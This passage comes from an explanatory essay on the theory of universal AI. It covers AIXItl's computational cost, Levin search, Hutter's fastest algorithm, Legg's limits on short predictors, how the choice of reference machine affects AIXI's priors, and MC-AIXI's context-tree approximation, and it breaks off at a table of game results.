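There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, and each may run for $t$ steps, so a cycle takes up to about $t \times 2^l$ steps. With $l = 100$ and only one step per program, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ steps. Yet 100 bits is only enough for 12 characters at eight bits each, too few for the one-line Python program that prints a trillion zeros.

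A single AIXItl cycle with 100-bit programs would take about 2,500 times as many steps as there were operations in the largest known AI training run. That run produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question for forecasters, cites the estimate, and Epoch AI still listed the run as the largest known in September 2026. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations for a leading model of 2026, and the ratio would still be almost 1,000. The comparison is rough because one training operation does more work than one step of a Turing machine, but the calculation also allows each program only one step, and a useful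 program would need far more.

Larger computers help AIXItl very little, because each additional bit of program length doubles the computation required. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. A fivefold increase would let AIXItl consider programs just over two bits longer.

The proof check in step 1 happens only once but takes even more computation. There are $2^{l_P}$ strings to check, and the time for each check is proportional to the square of the string's length. Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than $l$, because a proof about a program has to include the program. For proofs of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the check would take around $10^{307}$ steps.

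Hutter compared the basic idea to monkeys typing until one of them writes Shakespeare. He saw his real contribution as the rule for recognising the best output.

AIXItl's definition and program are both short, however. Hutter showed that the program's length grows only with the logarithm of $l \cdot t \cdot l_P$, because changing the limits changes only three numbers in the program and leaves the logic, the proof checker and the main loop the same. Given large enough limits and a suitable proof, AIXItl would match any computer program that outperformed humans, but running it would take a great deal of computation.

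Because AIXI is simple, Hutter disagreed about the theory with the many AI researchers who believe that intelligence is complicated and does not fit into a few formulas. He partly agreed with them about practice, and wrote that one should provide special-purpose algorithms from the beginning, probably many of them, to reduce the computation.

### Levin search

AIXItl gives every program the same amount of time. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a search method that gives shorter programs more time. It applies to problems where answers are easy to check. For example, the prime factors of a large number may be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying.

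Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of $l$ bits a share of $2^{-l}$ of the total time. It checks every answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes how an ordinary computer can do this one program at a time, in rounds with budgets of 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In a round with budget $T$, each program of $l$ bits runs for $T/2^l$ steps. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1, so no round exceeds its budget. Because the budgets double, those of all the earlier rounds add up to less than the budget of the last one.

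If some program of $l$ bits solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the time to check the solution, Levin search finds a solution in $2^l \times t$ steps, to within a small factor. For example, it would reach the answer of a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps after about a billion steps. If a 10-bit program also solves the problem but takes 500,000 steps, 500 times as many, the search reaches that program's answer first, after about half a billion steps, and stops there.

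Taking logarithms turns the product $2^l \times t$ into the sum $l + \log_2 t$, which is about 30 for the longer program and 29 for the shorter one. Levin search in effect tries programs in order of this sum. The same sum gives a version of Kolmogorov complexity that takes time into account, usually called Levin complexity:

$$K_t(x) := \min_{p}\,\{\,l(p) + \log_2 t : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \text{ in at most } t \text{ steps}\,\}$$

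In Levin complexity, one bit of program length counts as much as a doubling of the running time. The Python program for a trillion zeros has 136 bits and needs at least a trillion steps, which add another 40, for a total of about 176 bits. Unlike $K$, Levin complexity is computable. A program that contains $x$ and prints it gives an upper bound, and only finitely many combinations of program and time limit could give a lower value, so one can try them all.

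The factor $2^l$ makes Levin search useless for problems whose shortest solution is a long program. Chedid recalls Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal that a machine store its earlier solutions and refer to them when solving new problems, as people do. Suppose a solution consists of five 40-bit routines, 200 bits in all. If the machine has already stored the routines and can refer to each with 8 bits, the new program is only 40 bits long, and the factor drops from $2^{200}$ to $2^{40}$.

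Levin search needs a quick way to check solutions, but an agent usually has none because it doesn't see how much reward other actions would have brought.

### Hutter's fastest and shortest algorithm

If a problem has an exact formal description, a proof can take the place of the check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, used this to construct an algorithm that gets rid of the factor $2^l$ on the running time, at least for large inputs. It starts from any correct program for the problem, however slow, and runs three processes side by side:

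- One process gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program $p$ always gives the same answers as the original, and that its running time on an input $x$ never exceeds some bound $t_p(x)$.
- Another process also gets 10% and calculates these time bounds for the input at hand, to find out which of the programs is fastest for it.
- The last process gets 80% and runs the fastest program found so far, first for 1 step, then from the start again for 2, 4, 8 and so on. It stops everything when the program gives an answer.

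For every program $p$ that has such a proof, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps, where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on the program but not on the input. The factor of 5 comes from the last process. Because it restarts with doubled allowances, it may use up to four times the steps that the program needs, and it gets only 80% of the machine, and 4 divided by 0.8 is 5.

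Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose time grows as $n^{2.81}$, and nobody knew whether one existed whose time grows as slowly as $n^2 \log n$. If such a method exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large enough tables within about five times that method's running time, even though nobody has found the method.

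The trouble is in "large enough". Going through the proofs takes a fixed amount of time that does not depend on the input, and Hutter's formula for it is

$$c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(\text{proof})+1} \cdot O\bigl(l(\text{proof})^2\bigr).$$

For a proof of 1,000 bits, that is around $10^{309}$ steps. The standard method would finish sooner on any table with fewer than about $10^{102}$ rows. The other constant, $d_p$, is at least 40 times 2 to the power of the program's length, so the exponential factor has only moved into the constant. Hutter admitted that the constants are "tremendous" but hoped that replacing blind enumeration with better theorem provers could make them smaller.

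Hutter drew a second conclusion from the construction, which seems to favour compact programs. If the algorithm starts from the shortest program that provably solves the problem, however slow, the combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program, yet it obeys the same time bound. So on large enough inputs, a long program can be at most 5 times as fast as this short one. Hutter ended by asking whether the search for such programs leads to fast or slow ones at practical input sizes, and his examples suggested that it leads to slow ones.

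One could apply Hutter's fast algorithm to AIXItl itself, since AIXItl is an exactly specified program. Hutter mentions this as an elegant theoretical way to remove the factor $2^l$. But the algorithm can only approach the speed of the fastest program that provably behaves like AIXItl, and nobody has shown that this program would be much faster than AIXItl. The additive constants would also remain.

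### Why a powerful predictor cannot be short

AIXItl and Hutter's fast algorithm are short programs that take extremely long to run. Perhaps another short program could avoid this. But in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (first published in 2006), Legg (2018) proved that a short program cannot be a very general predictor, even with unlimited time and data.

A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that reads the beginning of any sequence of bits and always outputs a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The question is how long a predictor must be to learn every sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most $n$.

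For every predictor, there is a sequence on which it guesses every bit wrong. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The first bit is 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, and the second bit is 0. Continuing this way produces 101010…, an alternating sequence that is easy to continue.

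The rest of Legg's proof takes three steps:

1. The procedure just described is itself a program. It consists of the predictor plus a short loop that runs it and inverts its output. If the predictor $p$ has complexity $K(p)$, the sequence $\omega$ that defeats it has complexity $K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$, where the constant $c$ is the length of the loop.
2. Suppose $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It does not learn $\omega$, so $K(\omega)$ must be greater than $n$.
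3. Putting the two together gives $K(p) > n - c$.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. Guessing at random does not help, because the loop can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each bit and write down the less likely one, so the predictor does no better than chance. Solomonoff induction avoids this limit only because it is incomputable, so no program could contain it and invert its output.

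The theorem allows a predictor to be simpler than some of the sequences it learns. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complicated the beginning. One short predictor can also learn every sequence that repeats a fixed block, even a block of a trillion random bits, because it can pick up the block from the data. A predictor has to be long only if it must learn all sequences up to a given complexity.

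Legg also showed that a predictor of only slightly more than $n$ bits is enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits and follows one that fits the data. Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, so it cannot wait for all of them. It therefore stores the number $h$ of programs that produce output forever. To predict bit $k+1$, it runs all the programs until $h$ of them have produced $k+1$ bits, then uses bit $k+1$ of the first one whose earlier bits match the data. Programs that later stop may cause wrong predictions at first, but once $k$ is large enough, only the $h$ programs that never stop can produce $k+1$ bits.

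There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of up to $n$ bits, so it takes about $n + 1$ bits to write down $h$, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. In total,

$$K(p) < n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1) + c.$$

For $n = 100$, this comes to about 114 bits plus a constant. Nearly all of the predictor's length is used to encode the number $h$, which nobody has a general way to calculate.

Legg also proved that in any consistent system of logic that can express the statement "$p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$", no true statement of this form has a proof beyond some value of $n$. If one did, a program could go through all proofs in order until it found one, and then print the predictor $p$ that the proof is about. This program would be short, since it contains only the rules of the logic, a search loop and the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. So $p$ would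 have a short description. For large enough $n$, this contradicts the fact that $p$ must have a complexity of about $n$.

Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of logic and reference machine, this happens at around $n = 1{,}000$. People could still build a more powerful predictor and see it succeed, but they could not prove that it learns every sequence of that complexity. He infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends these conclusions to agents that act for reward, because an agent has to predict which actions will be rewarded. For example, an environment that rewards each correctly guessed bit is hard if its sequence is hard to predict.

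### Paying in bits or in time

Legg's theorem seems to contradict Hutter's. AIXItl's program stays short however large $l$ is, so by Legg's argument it fails to predict some fairly simple sequence. Yet Hutter proved that, for any $l$, AIXItl matches every program of up to $l$ bits whose estimates of its own performance can be justified.

Both results can be true because Hutter's theorem covers only competitors that run within AIXItl's limit of $t$ steps. A short program can produce the troublesome sequence by Legg's method, but it has to run AIXItl for each bit and invert the output. This takes about $t \times 2^l$ steps, far more than the limit allows.

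Legg traced the need for long predictors to sequences that require an enormous amount of computation. He describes a fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program writes the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, at least once $n$ is large. That includes every sequence that anyone could compute for long in practice. After $n$ bits of data, the predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, and predicts the next bit with the first one that fits them. After 50 bits, a single guess takes about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps. So if computing time were unlimited, a short program would be enough for all practical purposes, and Legg's theorem would hardly matter.

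Legg remarks that his proof works for any measure of complexity, including ones that count computing time, provided that inverting a bit adds little complexity under that measure. Levin's sum of program length and the logarithm of running time meets this condition. The same steps therefore give a bound for Levin's sum, though Legg does not state it.

Take a predictor of $l(p)$ bits that keeps its working notes from one guess to the next and never needs more than $t(p)$ steps for a guess. The program that inverts its guesses is longer by a fixed number of bits and slower by a fixed factor. Its sum of length and log time is therefore higher by at most some constant $c$. If the predictor learns every sequence for which this sum is at most $n$, then

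$$l(p) + \log_2 t(p) \ge n - c.$$

For $n = 100$, and leaving out the constant, the bound allows the following combinations:

| Program length in bits | Minimum steps per guess |
|---|---|
| 20 | about $10^{24}$ |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 80 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 1 |

Each bit that a designer removes from the program can double its running time. AIXItl is at one extreme of this tradeoff, with a short program and a running time of about $t \times 2^l$.

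A short but slow predictor certainly exists. For each guess, it runs every program of $l$ bits, for all $l$ up to $n$, for $2^{n-l}$ steps, and drops those that are too slow or contradict the data. With the same shares as in Levin search, this takes about $2^n$ steps per guess. Every mistake eliminates at least one program, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Its code contains little besides the number $n$. The bound also permits a fast predictor of about $n$ bits, but does not show that anybody could write one. A fast predictor that learns all these sequences might have to be much longer.

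Encryption gives a simpler case of the same exchange. Hutter discusses RSA, a cipher whose public key is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt messages quickly. AIXI needs very little information to learn decryption, since the primes follow from the public key, but finding them takes extremely long. In a 2,048-bit key, each prime has about 1,024 bits. A program that stores one of the primes is 1,024 bits longer and decrypts at once. A program that tries every possible divisor saves those bits but may need up to $2^{1024}$ trials. Much faster factoring methods are known, but none is practical for keys of this size. A better method can therefore lower the total for a particular problem, but no method can lower it below $n - c$ for every sequence.

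Data can also supply some of the bits. Apart from a constant, a trained predictor is no more complex than its learner $L$ and its data $D$ together, so Legg's original theorem implies that $K(L) + K(D)$ must be at least about $n$.

### How large a core the bound requires

These are worst-case bounds. To pass Legg's test, a predictor must learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. His proof uses a sequence constructed from the predictor's own code, and there is no reason to expect such a sequence in nature. The theorem is compatible with a short, fast program that learns every pattern people care about and misses only contrived ones.

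Competition is a partial exception. In a guessing game where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match, a player who has a copy of the opponent's program and enough time to run it can win every round. Hutter notes that in strategic games the environment includes another player, who may be very complex and hard to calculate. An agent facing such opponents has a reason to be longer or slower than they are, but how much longer or slower depends on the opponents.

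Nobody knows what value of $n$ our world requires. Running time can make up for only a small part of it. The Grok 4 training run used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is fewer than $2^{89}$, so a predictor that used that many operations on every guess could shorten its program by at most 89 bits. If $n$ is 1,000, the program would still need at least about 900 bits, or a little over 110 characters, which would be a very compact core. If $n$ is a billion, almost all of the billion bits have to come from the program or from data, so a small core could meet the bound only by learning nearly all of them from data.

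Hutter takes seriously the possibility that the necessary information is large and hard to obtain. He cites the number $\Omega$, whose first $n$ binary digits contain the answers to $2^n$ questions that no general method can decide. Legg's stored number $h$ similarly encodes, in about $n$ bits, which of some $2^{n+1}$ programs run forever. Hutter writes that evolution has had enormous computing power and may have coded something like $\Omega$ into human genes, where it guides our reasoning. If so, engineers could copy the information from genes or brains into a machine, but they could not derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI.

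## How much the choice of prior decides

An agent can get information it needs from its program, from data, or from the reference machine. The machine determines how long every program is, and therefore how likely the agent considers each environment before observing anything. Hutter's definition of AIXI allows any universal machine.

It is easy to build a universal machine that gives a large weight to any chosen environment, however odd. The machine reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, it simulates the chosen environment. If the bit is 1, it passes the rest of the program to an ordinary universal machine, so it can still run everything and is itself universal. The chosen environment now has a one-bit program and a weight of one half, while every other program is one bit longer than on the ordinary machine.

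### Why a predictor recovers

Favouring one hypothesis in this way does a predictor little harm. If the favoured hypothesis is that every bit will be a 1, the predictor drops it once a 0 appears. The number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. The new machine makes that program one bit longer, which raises the bound by only one mistake. In general, changing the machine raises the bound by at most the length in bits of the translating program, however long the sequence is.

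Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff induction* that the qualification "up to a constant" can still matter. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as sequences get longer, but for any fixed sequence, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes.

A practical learner is closer to the second case, because its data are limited. Suppose a pattern takes 1,000 bits to describe on one machine and 11,000 on another, and the learner will see 5,000 bits of data. With the first machine, the learner is guaranteed to make at most 1,000 mistakes. With the second, the limit is 11,000, which guarantees nothing because the learner will make only 5,000 predictions.

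The constant can matter even more for a predictor that only approximates the ideal one. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that learns from data weighted by one machine and then predicts data weighted by another. If complexities on the two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, the error bound multiplies the predictor's remaining training error by up to $4^c$. An environment's weight can change by a factor of $2^c$, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 can contribute another $2^c$. For $c = 10$ the factor is about a million, and for $c = 100$ about $10^{60}$. The actual error may be far below the bound, but the bound is of little use unless the machines are very similar.

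### The indifference prior

An acting agent, by contrast, may never correct a wrong belief about an action it doesn't try. Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI cannot have an invariance theorem. They constructed two kinds of universal machine that ruin AIXI's behaviour.

One choice of prior makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. Suppose the agent lives for $m$ cycles and chooses between actions 0 and 1 in each. The prior comes from a modified universal Turing machine that treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key. In each cycle, if the corresponding bit of the key is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it.

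All keys have the same length, so they all have the same weight. In an environment that rewards action 1 in the first cycle, half the keys leave the agent's action unchanged and half swap it, so both actions have the same expected reward. Experience doesn't help the agent, because each cycle uses a new bit of the key, as in a one-time pad, and learning one bit reveals nothing about the next. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

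Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, because every program on it has more than $m$ bits. The machine also has to match the agent's lifetime, so the proof no longer applies if the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same.

### The dogmatic prior

The other construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$ that one cares to choose. Leike and Hutter add an environment $\nu$, which behaves exactly like the agent's original mixture of environments, $\xi$, for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives zero reward from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new prior puts most of its weight on this threat:

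$$\xi' := \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Leike and Hutter discount future rewards and scale them so that the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1.

The proof compares what AIXI expects from obeying and from disobeying:

1. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees. No observation favours one over the other, so their shares of the agent's belief stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ forever.
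2. If the agent continues to follow $\pi$, both hypotheses promise the same value $V$.
3. If it departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ promises nothing and $\xi$ promises at most 1. The expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

So whenever $V$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, AIXI's only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes. It departs from the policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

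Suppose an agent can play one of two slot machines in each cycle. The left one pays 0.1 on average and the right one 0.9. The policy is to always play the left one, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. After a million cycles, the agent knows very well what the left machine pays, but it is still about 95% sure that playing the right one would end all reward. It expects at most 0.048 from trying the right machine, so it keeps playing the left.

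This agent correctly predicts everything it sees, and AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth on any of these machines. It keeps its belief about the right slot machine because that belief stops it from trying the machine. Leike and Hutter point out that Bayesian agents in general, not just AIXI, can get stuck in the same way if one may choose their priors freely.

### How the intelligence score reverses

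Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of an agent's values over all environments, and its weights also depend on the machine. In the earlier example, environments A, B and C had programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. The generalist scored about 0.091, and the specialist who was perfect in C and useless elsewhere scored about 0.001. On a machine where A takes 10 bits and C takes 3, the same specialist scores 0.125 and the same generalist about 0.029.

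Leike and Hutter show that such reversals can be almost total. With the score fixed, a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy can bring AIXI arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine behind the score, so that 99% of the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Conversely, for every computable policy, including the policy of doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

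Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if all computable environments count, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine does not set AIXI apart from other policies. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. A "buddy" environment replays that history and then gives full reward forever for the given policy's choice and nothing for the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good in every environment.

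Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Once a universal Turing machine is chosen, the intelligence score is well defined and AIXI gets the highest score. But the theory gives no reason to prefer that machine to one that ranks agents in the opposite order.

### What the machine's length reveals

These results undercut the argument that AIXI's short formula implies a compact core. With a suitable machine, the same one-line formula produces nearly any behaviour, so the formula alone explains very little of what makes an agent competent. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for an expert surgeon's policy would perform surgery well, but only because the machine contained that policy.

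Leike and Hutter estimate that describing the dogmatic machine on the original machine takes about as many bits as describing the original machine, the policy $\pi$ and the number $\varepsilon$ together. If the surgeon's policy takes a billion bits, the dogmatic machine takes about a billion bits too, so the agent is no longer compact once the machine's length is counted.

But a short machine can still be a bad one. The policy of doing nothing takes very few bits to describe, so the corresponding dogmatic machine can be nearly as short as the original. Translating programs between the two can also take few extra bits. Running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ more bits, rounded up, or 10 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Yet AIXI may explore and learn on the original machine, while on the dogmatic one with this $\varepsilon$ it does nothing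 as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

This result is mixed evidence for a compact core. A few bits in the right place can decide whether an agent is useful, which fits the idea that a small insight could matter enormously. But AIXI's formula doesn't contain those bits, so whoever builds the agent has to find them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

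The no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where someone tries to avoid choosing a prior by treating all possibilities alike. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, for methods that search for the best candidate in a finite set. If every way of assigning values to the candidates is equally likely, all methods that never check a candidate twice perform equally well on average.

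The equivalent for prediction is easy to prove. Suppose all sequences of $n$ bits are equally likely. Then, after any beginning, half of the possible sequences continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Even after a hundred 1s in a row, a predictor that guesses 1 is right in half the cases, and so is one that guesses 0. So every predictor gets half the bits right on average, whether it uses Solomonoff's method or tosses a coin.

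Sterkenburg gives the usual lesson that every learning method needs assumptions and succeeds only where they hold. He adds that the exact result depends on how one defines the learning problem and success, and that free lunches do exist when the requirements are weak enough.

The theorem gives every sequence the same probability. This is a strong assumption, because it means that the data are coin tosses and the past carries no information about the future. Nearly all long sequences are incompressible, so the average consists almost entirely of cases with nothing to learn. The theorem therefore does not show that all methods are equally good in the actual world.

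The result no longer holds with other weights. Under the uniform assumption, a run of a hundred 1s has a probability of $2^{-100}$. If a 20-bit program prints 1s forever, the universal prior gives the same run a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, about $10^{24}$ times as much. Solomonoff's method therefore assigns a high probability to the run continuing, which improves its predictions wherever such regularities are common. Its predictions are worse in worlds that break these regularities, but people may never encounter those worlds.

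The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that assumes nothing, but a compact core could contain assumptions. The theorem does not determine how many bits they take. The assumption that the data come from some computable process can be stated in a few words, though Sterkenburg finds it hard to judge whether it holds in nature. Assumptions that make learning fast in a particular world might be far longer.

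How fast a predictor learns depends on the weight it gives to the right hypothesis. Logarithmic loss, a standard measure of error, is one bit when the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. Sterkenburg shows that the total loss of a weighted mixture exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight $w$ by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits. For a weight of one in a million, this limit is about 20 bits, whether the hypothesis has a short program or a long one. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Occam's razor explains why the method works. The method is reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class.

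### The search for a natural machine

A theorem that rules out the dogmatic prior because its machine is too contrived would need a definition of "natural" that doesn't already depend on a choice of machine.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) starts from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. A universal machine fed random bits has some probability of imitating another universal machine, which may then imitate another, and so on. If this process had a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that stays the same from one step to the next, each machine's probability would measure how natural it is. Müller proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all machines, and he thought the reason suggested that every other attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants must fail too. Restricting the process to a smaller class of machines may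 remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine, but somebody has to choose the class.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) proposes an experimental test instead. It starts from a reference distribution of how often computations produce different strings, and calls a machine natural if it ranks the strings in nearly the same order. A tailor-made machine with very different outputs would fail. But the test works only if one already accepts the reference distribution as natural.

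Hutter had suggested requiring a short translating program between the chosen machine and a reference machine. As Leike and Hutter acknowledge, this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The requirement would also allow the machine that makes AIXI do nothing, because its translating program is only a few bits long.

### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter blame AIXI's trouble on a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward while it still knows little, so it relies on its prior and never gathers the evidence that would correct it. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp has an extra rule that makes it explore, and its average performance approaches the best achievable, whichever reference machine it uses.

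Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, get a related result from a simpler rule. Their agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but acts at random with a small probability $\tau$. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, provided its hypotheses include the truth about the rewards its own behaviour will bring. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this for every computable environment if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

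The exploration can be rare. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.95, Kim and Lee's condition allows $\tau = 0.0005$, or one random action in 2,000 cycles. At this rate, the agent at the slot machines would try the right one about once in 4,000 cycles and find that nothing terrible happened.

But the guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. It also compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap satisfies it automatically. Leike and Hutter raise this problem for BayesExp, which sometimes has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If the dogma is true, the agent loses all future reward the first time it randomly disobeys.

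Exploration makes the prior less important where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter mention a class of fully observable environments in which an agent can always return to any earlier situation. In these environments, an ordinary Bayesian agent that plans further and further ahead ends up acting optimally without any extra exploration.

### Agreeing on a machine, or learning one

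Recent work mostly no longer tries to derive the machine from first principles. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Researchers could still write programs in their preferred languages, but each language would need an interpreter for the common machine, and the error bounds would explicitly count that interpreter as background information. Claims about a compact core also need to count the background information they rely on.

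*Realism about the external world* (2026) applies a stricter test to a theory based on algorithmic probability, counting only what holds on every universal machine as a prediction of the theory. Sequence prediction would pass this test fairly well, because Solomonoff's method converges on computable data whichever machine is used. Very little of AIXI would pass, because Leike and Hutter show that for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal machine on which that policy is the only optimal one.

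One could also spread the weight over all machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) does this and proves that it gives the same class of priors as picking a single machine. Somebody must then choose the machines' initial weights, but data can shift them towards machines that predict well. If the true source of the data starts with a weight of one in a million, the method's total loss is at most about 20 bits more than the true source's, however many sequences the dataset contains. This helps a predictor but not a dogmatic agent, because while the agent obeys, it sees nothing that contradicts the threat of hell.

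The prior can also affect how agents treat each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that regard themselves as part of the world and still use a Solomonoff prior, which favors worlds with shorter programs. A world of similar agents has a shorter program than a world of dissimilar ones, because similar agents' programs can be compressed together. The agent therefore expects others to resemble it, and may cooperate with a copy of itself where standard game theory recommends betrayal. How much shorter the program is depends partly on the choice of universal machine.

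*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter and Legg, acknowledges that the choice of machine may matter in practice. To address this, it suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. The data would supply the preferences that the mathematics leaves open. The learner could still be short, but much of what made its prior good would be learned from the data.

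## Working approximations: from context trees to large neural networks

A learner that has to run on a real computer can't give weight to every program. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, since AIXItl is far too slow to be practical. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW (MC-AIXI for short), keeps both parts of the AIXI equation, prediction and planning, but handles each with a method that needs much less computation.

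### Context trees instead of programs

For prediction, MC-AIXI considers a set of trees instead of the set of all programs. The agent writes its whole history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Each tree is a rule for how many recent bits to use. One tree, for example, uses only the last bit if that bit is a 1, and the last two bits if it is a 0. The agent counts which bits have followed each of the tree's contexts. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a context, the tree's probability that the next bit is a 1 is

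$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

After three ones and no zeros, this is 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

The agent doesn't know which tree fits its environment, so it averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth $D$. A tree that takes $n$ bits to describe has a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, so the tree that ignores the history, which takes one bit, starts with a weight of one half. These weights favour simplicity as Solomonoff's do, but they depend on the length of a tree's description instead of the length of a program.

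There are 5 trees of depth up to 2, 677 of depth up to 4 and 458,330 of depth up to 5. MC-AIXI used depths of up to 96, where the number is far too large for any computer to list them. Context-tree weighting, a method from data compression, calculates the exact average without listing the trees. At each point $n$ where a tree could stop or use one more bit, the method stores a weighted probability of the data:

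$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\mathrm{count}}^{n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

The first term covers the trees that stop there and use the counts. The second covers all trees that use another bit, which may be 0 or 1. Because the trees share these points, a new bit affects only one path of at most $D + 1$ points. With a depth of 96, the agent updates 97 numbers for each bit it predicts.

Using context trees makes the agent less general, because a tree can represent only patterns in the last $D$ or so bits. In the version of Pacman that Veness and colleagues used, each cycle takes 26 bits, so 96 bits cover about four moves, and the agent cannot remember where it saw food ten moves ago.

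MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures. In Pacman, each cycle has four actions and up to $2^{24}$ possible perceptions, so an exhaustive plan for four cycles would have to consider up to $2^{104}$ futures, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$. MC-AIXI uses its own model to simulate a few hundred or a few thousand of them. It more often tries actions that did best in earlier simulations, but also returns to actions it has rarely tried. Veness and colleagues show that with enough simulations, its estimates of the actions' values converge to those an exhaustive planner would calculate from the same model.

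### What MC-AIXI learned to play

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small games without giving it the rules, and its only input was bits. In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. It loses 1 point each time it listens, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time, and 100 points if it opens the wrong door. In Extended Tiger, the agent can listen only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door. The games also included Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker with three cards.

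After learning, the agent came close to the best possible score in eight of the games. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* reports the following scores, along with the experience and computing time they required:

| Game | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
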